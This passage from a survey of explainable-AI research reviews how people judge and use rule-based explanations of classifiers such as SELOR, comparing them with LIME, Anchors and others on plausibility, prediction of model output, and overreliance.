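Lee and colleagues noticed that SELOR's rules for reviews of local businesses often included the word "vegas", which didn't seem to express an opinion. They then barred the word from the model's rules without retraining the model. Among the 169 reviews whose rules had contained "vegas", accuracy rose from 89.94 to 90.53 per cent, which is one more correct review. SELOR's average confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.80.

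"Vegas" could still have been relevant even though accuracy barely changed, because SELOR replaced it with other words, sometimes with "las". One review that SELOR had misclassified using "vegas" now received a rule containing "tasteless" and was classified correctly. Another, which contained no obvious opinion, went from right to wrong. Lee and colleagues concluded that "vegas" might be useful evidence after all.

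### Agreeing with a rule

Lee and colleagues also asked nine native English speakers to judge SELOR's explanations. Each participant saw 50 reviews and 50 census records, each with explanations from five methods. All the explanations had the same format, a list of the features that its method identified as important. Participants marked an explanation as good if it led naturally to the prediction, and they also chose the best one.

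| Method | Good, reviews | Good, census | Best, reviews | Best, census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELOR, one rule per input | 94.4% | 90.7% | 46.7% | 65.1% |
| LIME, linear weights | 89.8% | 42.7% | 34.2% | 1.3% |
| Anchors, post-hoc rules | 84.4% | 52.7% | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| RCN, soft attention over fixed rules | 64.0% | 60.9% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| SENN, self-explaining linear model | 34.4% | 46.0% | 2.4% | 9.6% |

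RCN is the closest of these methods to soft selection. Participants rejected more than a third of its explanations, although it classified the reviews about as well as SELOR did. For one enthusiastic review of a dentist, RCN's explanation listed "amazing" and the absence of "went", "seeing" and "did". People may dislike such a list even if it correctly describes what the network used. Lee and colleagues define their measure, human precision, as agreement with the model's reasons. Like the students' verdicts on DRUM's rules, it measures how plausible the explanations seem to people rather than how faithful they are to the model.

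People can be wrong about which features are useful. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) examined words that unexpectedly predict a review's sentiment. Without help, only half of the participants judged correctly which sentiment a word pointed to, and only half of those thought that a model should treat it as strong evidence. Seeing how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews improved both judgments. People may therefore give a low rating to an explanation that lists such a word because they don't know about the real pattern behind it.

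### Predicting the model

A more direct test is to give people an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports such an experiment by Hase and Bansal. Participants predicted the output correctly 81.9 per cent of the time with LIME's weights and 75.8 per cent with rules from Anchors. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 9 points, so the difference between them is uncertain.

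Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, ran a much larger comparison, with 340 participants and 27,600 trials. Participants saw linear weights, a decision tree or both, and predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. They also tried to change one property so that the network would give a different answer. The weights helped most with the wines, whose properties had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms, whose pattern was less linear. Having to remember the tree instead of reading it made predictions less accurate, but having to remember the weights did not. Participants found it harder to change the network's answer than to predict it.

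In a smaller study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud. Students who used the weights often ignored small terms and estimated the total roughly, which was difficult when it was close to the boundary between the two answers. Students who used the tree followed its branches but sometimes remembered the wrong threshold. A person who predicts a soft-selection network from its list has to do both tasks, deciding how far each rule holds and then adding up the weighted results. None of these prediction studies used such a network. The weights and trees in *Rules or Weights?* came from simple models that imitated the neural network.

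Even a correct explanation may help only some people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told 200 participants that an AI was sorting wavy curves into two classes. The class depended on whether a particular stretch of the curve contained a peak or a dip, and a heatmap highlighted that stretch with varying accuracy. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more curves without feedback.

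| Overlap between heatmap and deciding stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Baer and colleagues tested people using heatmaps and an artificial classifier, in a task where guessing would give 50 per cent. With fully correct heatmaps, some participants predicted very well while others stayed close to guessing. With 70 per cent overlap or less, nobody got more than 75 per cent right. Some participants predicted the class accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. These figures may not apply to rules, but they are a reason to test people directly even when someone has proved that a list of rules is faithful.

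### Catching errors and the size of the rulebook

Rule explanations can also make people more confident without improving their decisions. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants scored an average of 2.27 out of 4 before seeing rule explanations and 2.23 afterwards, but their confidence rose. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule explanations often led people to rely more on an AI's predictions, even when those predictions were wrong. People who find a rule sensible may stop looking for mistakes in how it applies to a particular case.

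The most useful kind of explanation depends on the task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) used simulated readers to decide which comparisons to run. Faithful explanations worked best for finding out whether a model used a forbidden feature. Short explanations worked as well as faithful ones for predicting the model's output without time pressure, and better under time pressure. A shortened rulebook could therefore help someone predict the output quickly but omit the rule an auditor is looking for.

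Longer explanations also take more effort. According to the 2025 survey, Narayanan and colleagues tested 100 people and found that larger explanations slowed them down and left them less satisfied. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes six similar experiments, which varied the number of rules and terms in descriptions of an imaginary alien's habits. People don't always prefer the shortest rule, though. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), which draws on nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people, questions the common assumption that simpler rules are easier to understand. It studied how plausible people found the rules, so it doesn't show that longer rules help them predict a model's output.

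Shortening a rule learner's list of rules can also reduce its accuracy. Cutting FLARE from up to 960 rules to an average of 33 lowered its macro-F1 from 77.67 to 74.00. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did not measure how well people understand either version.
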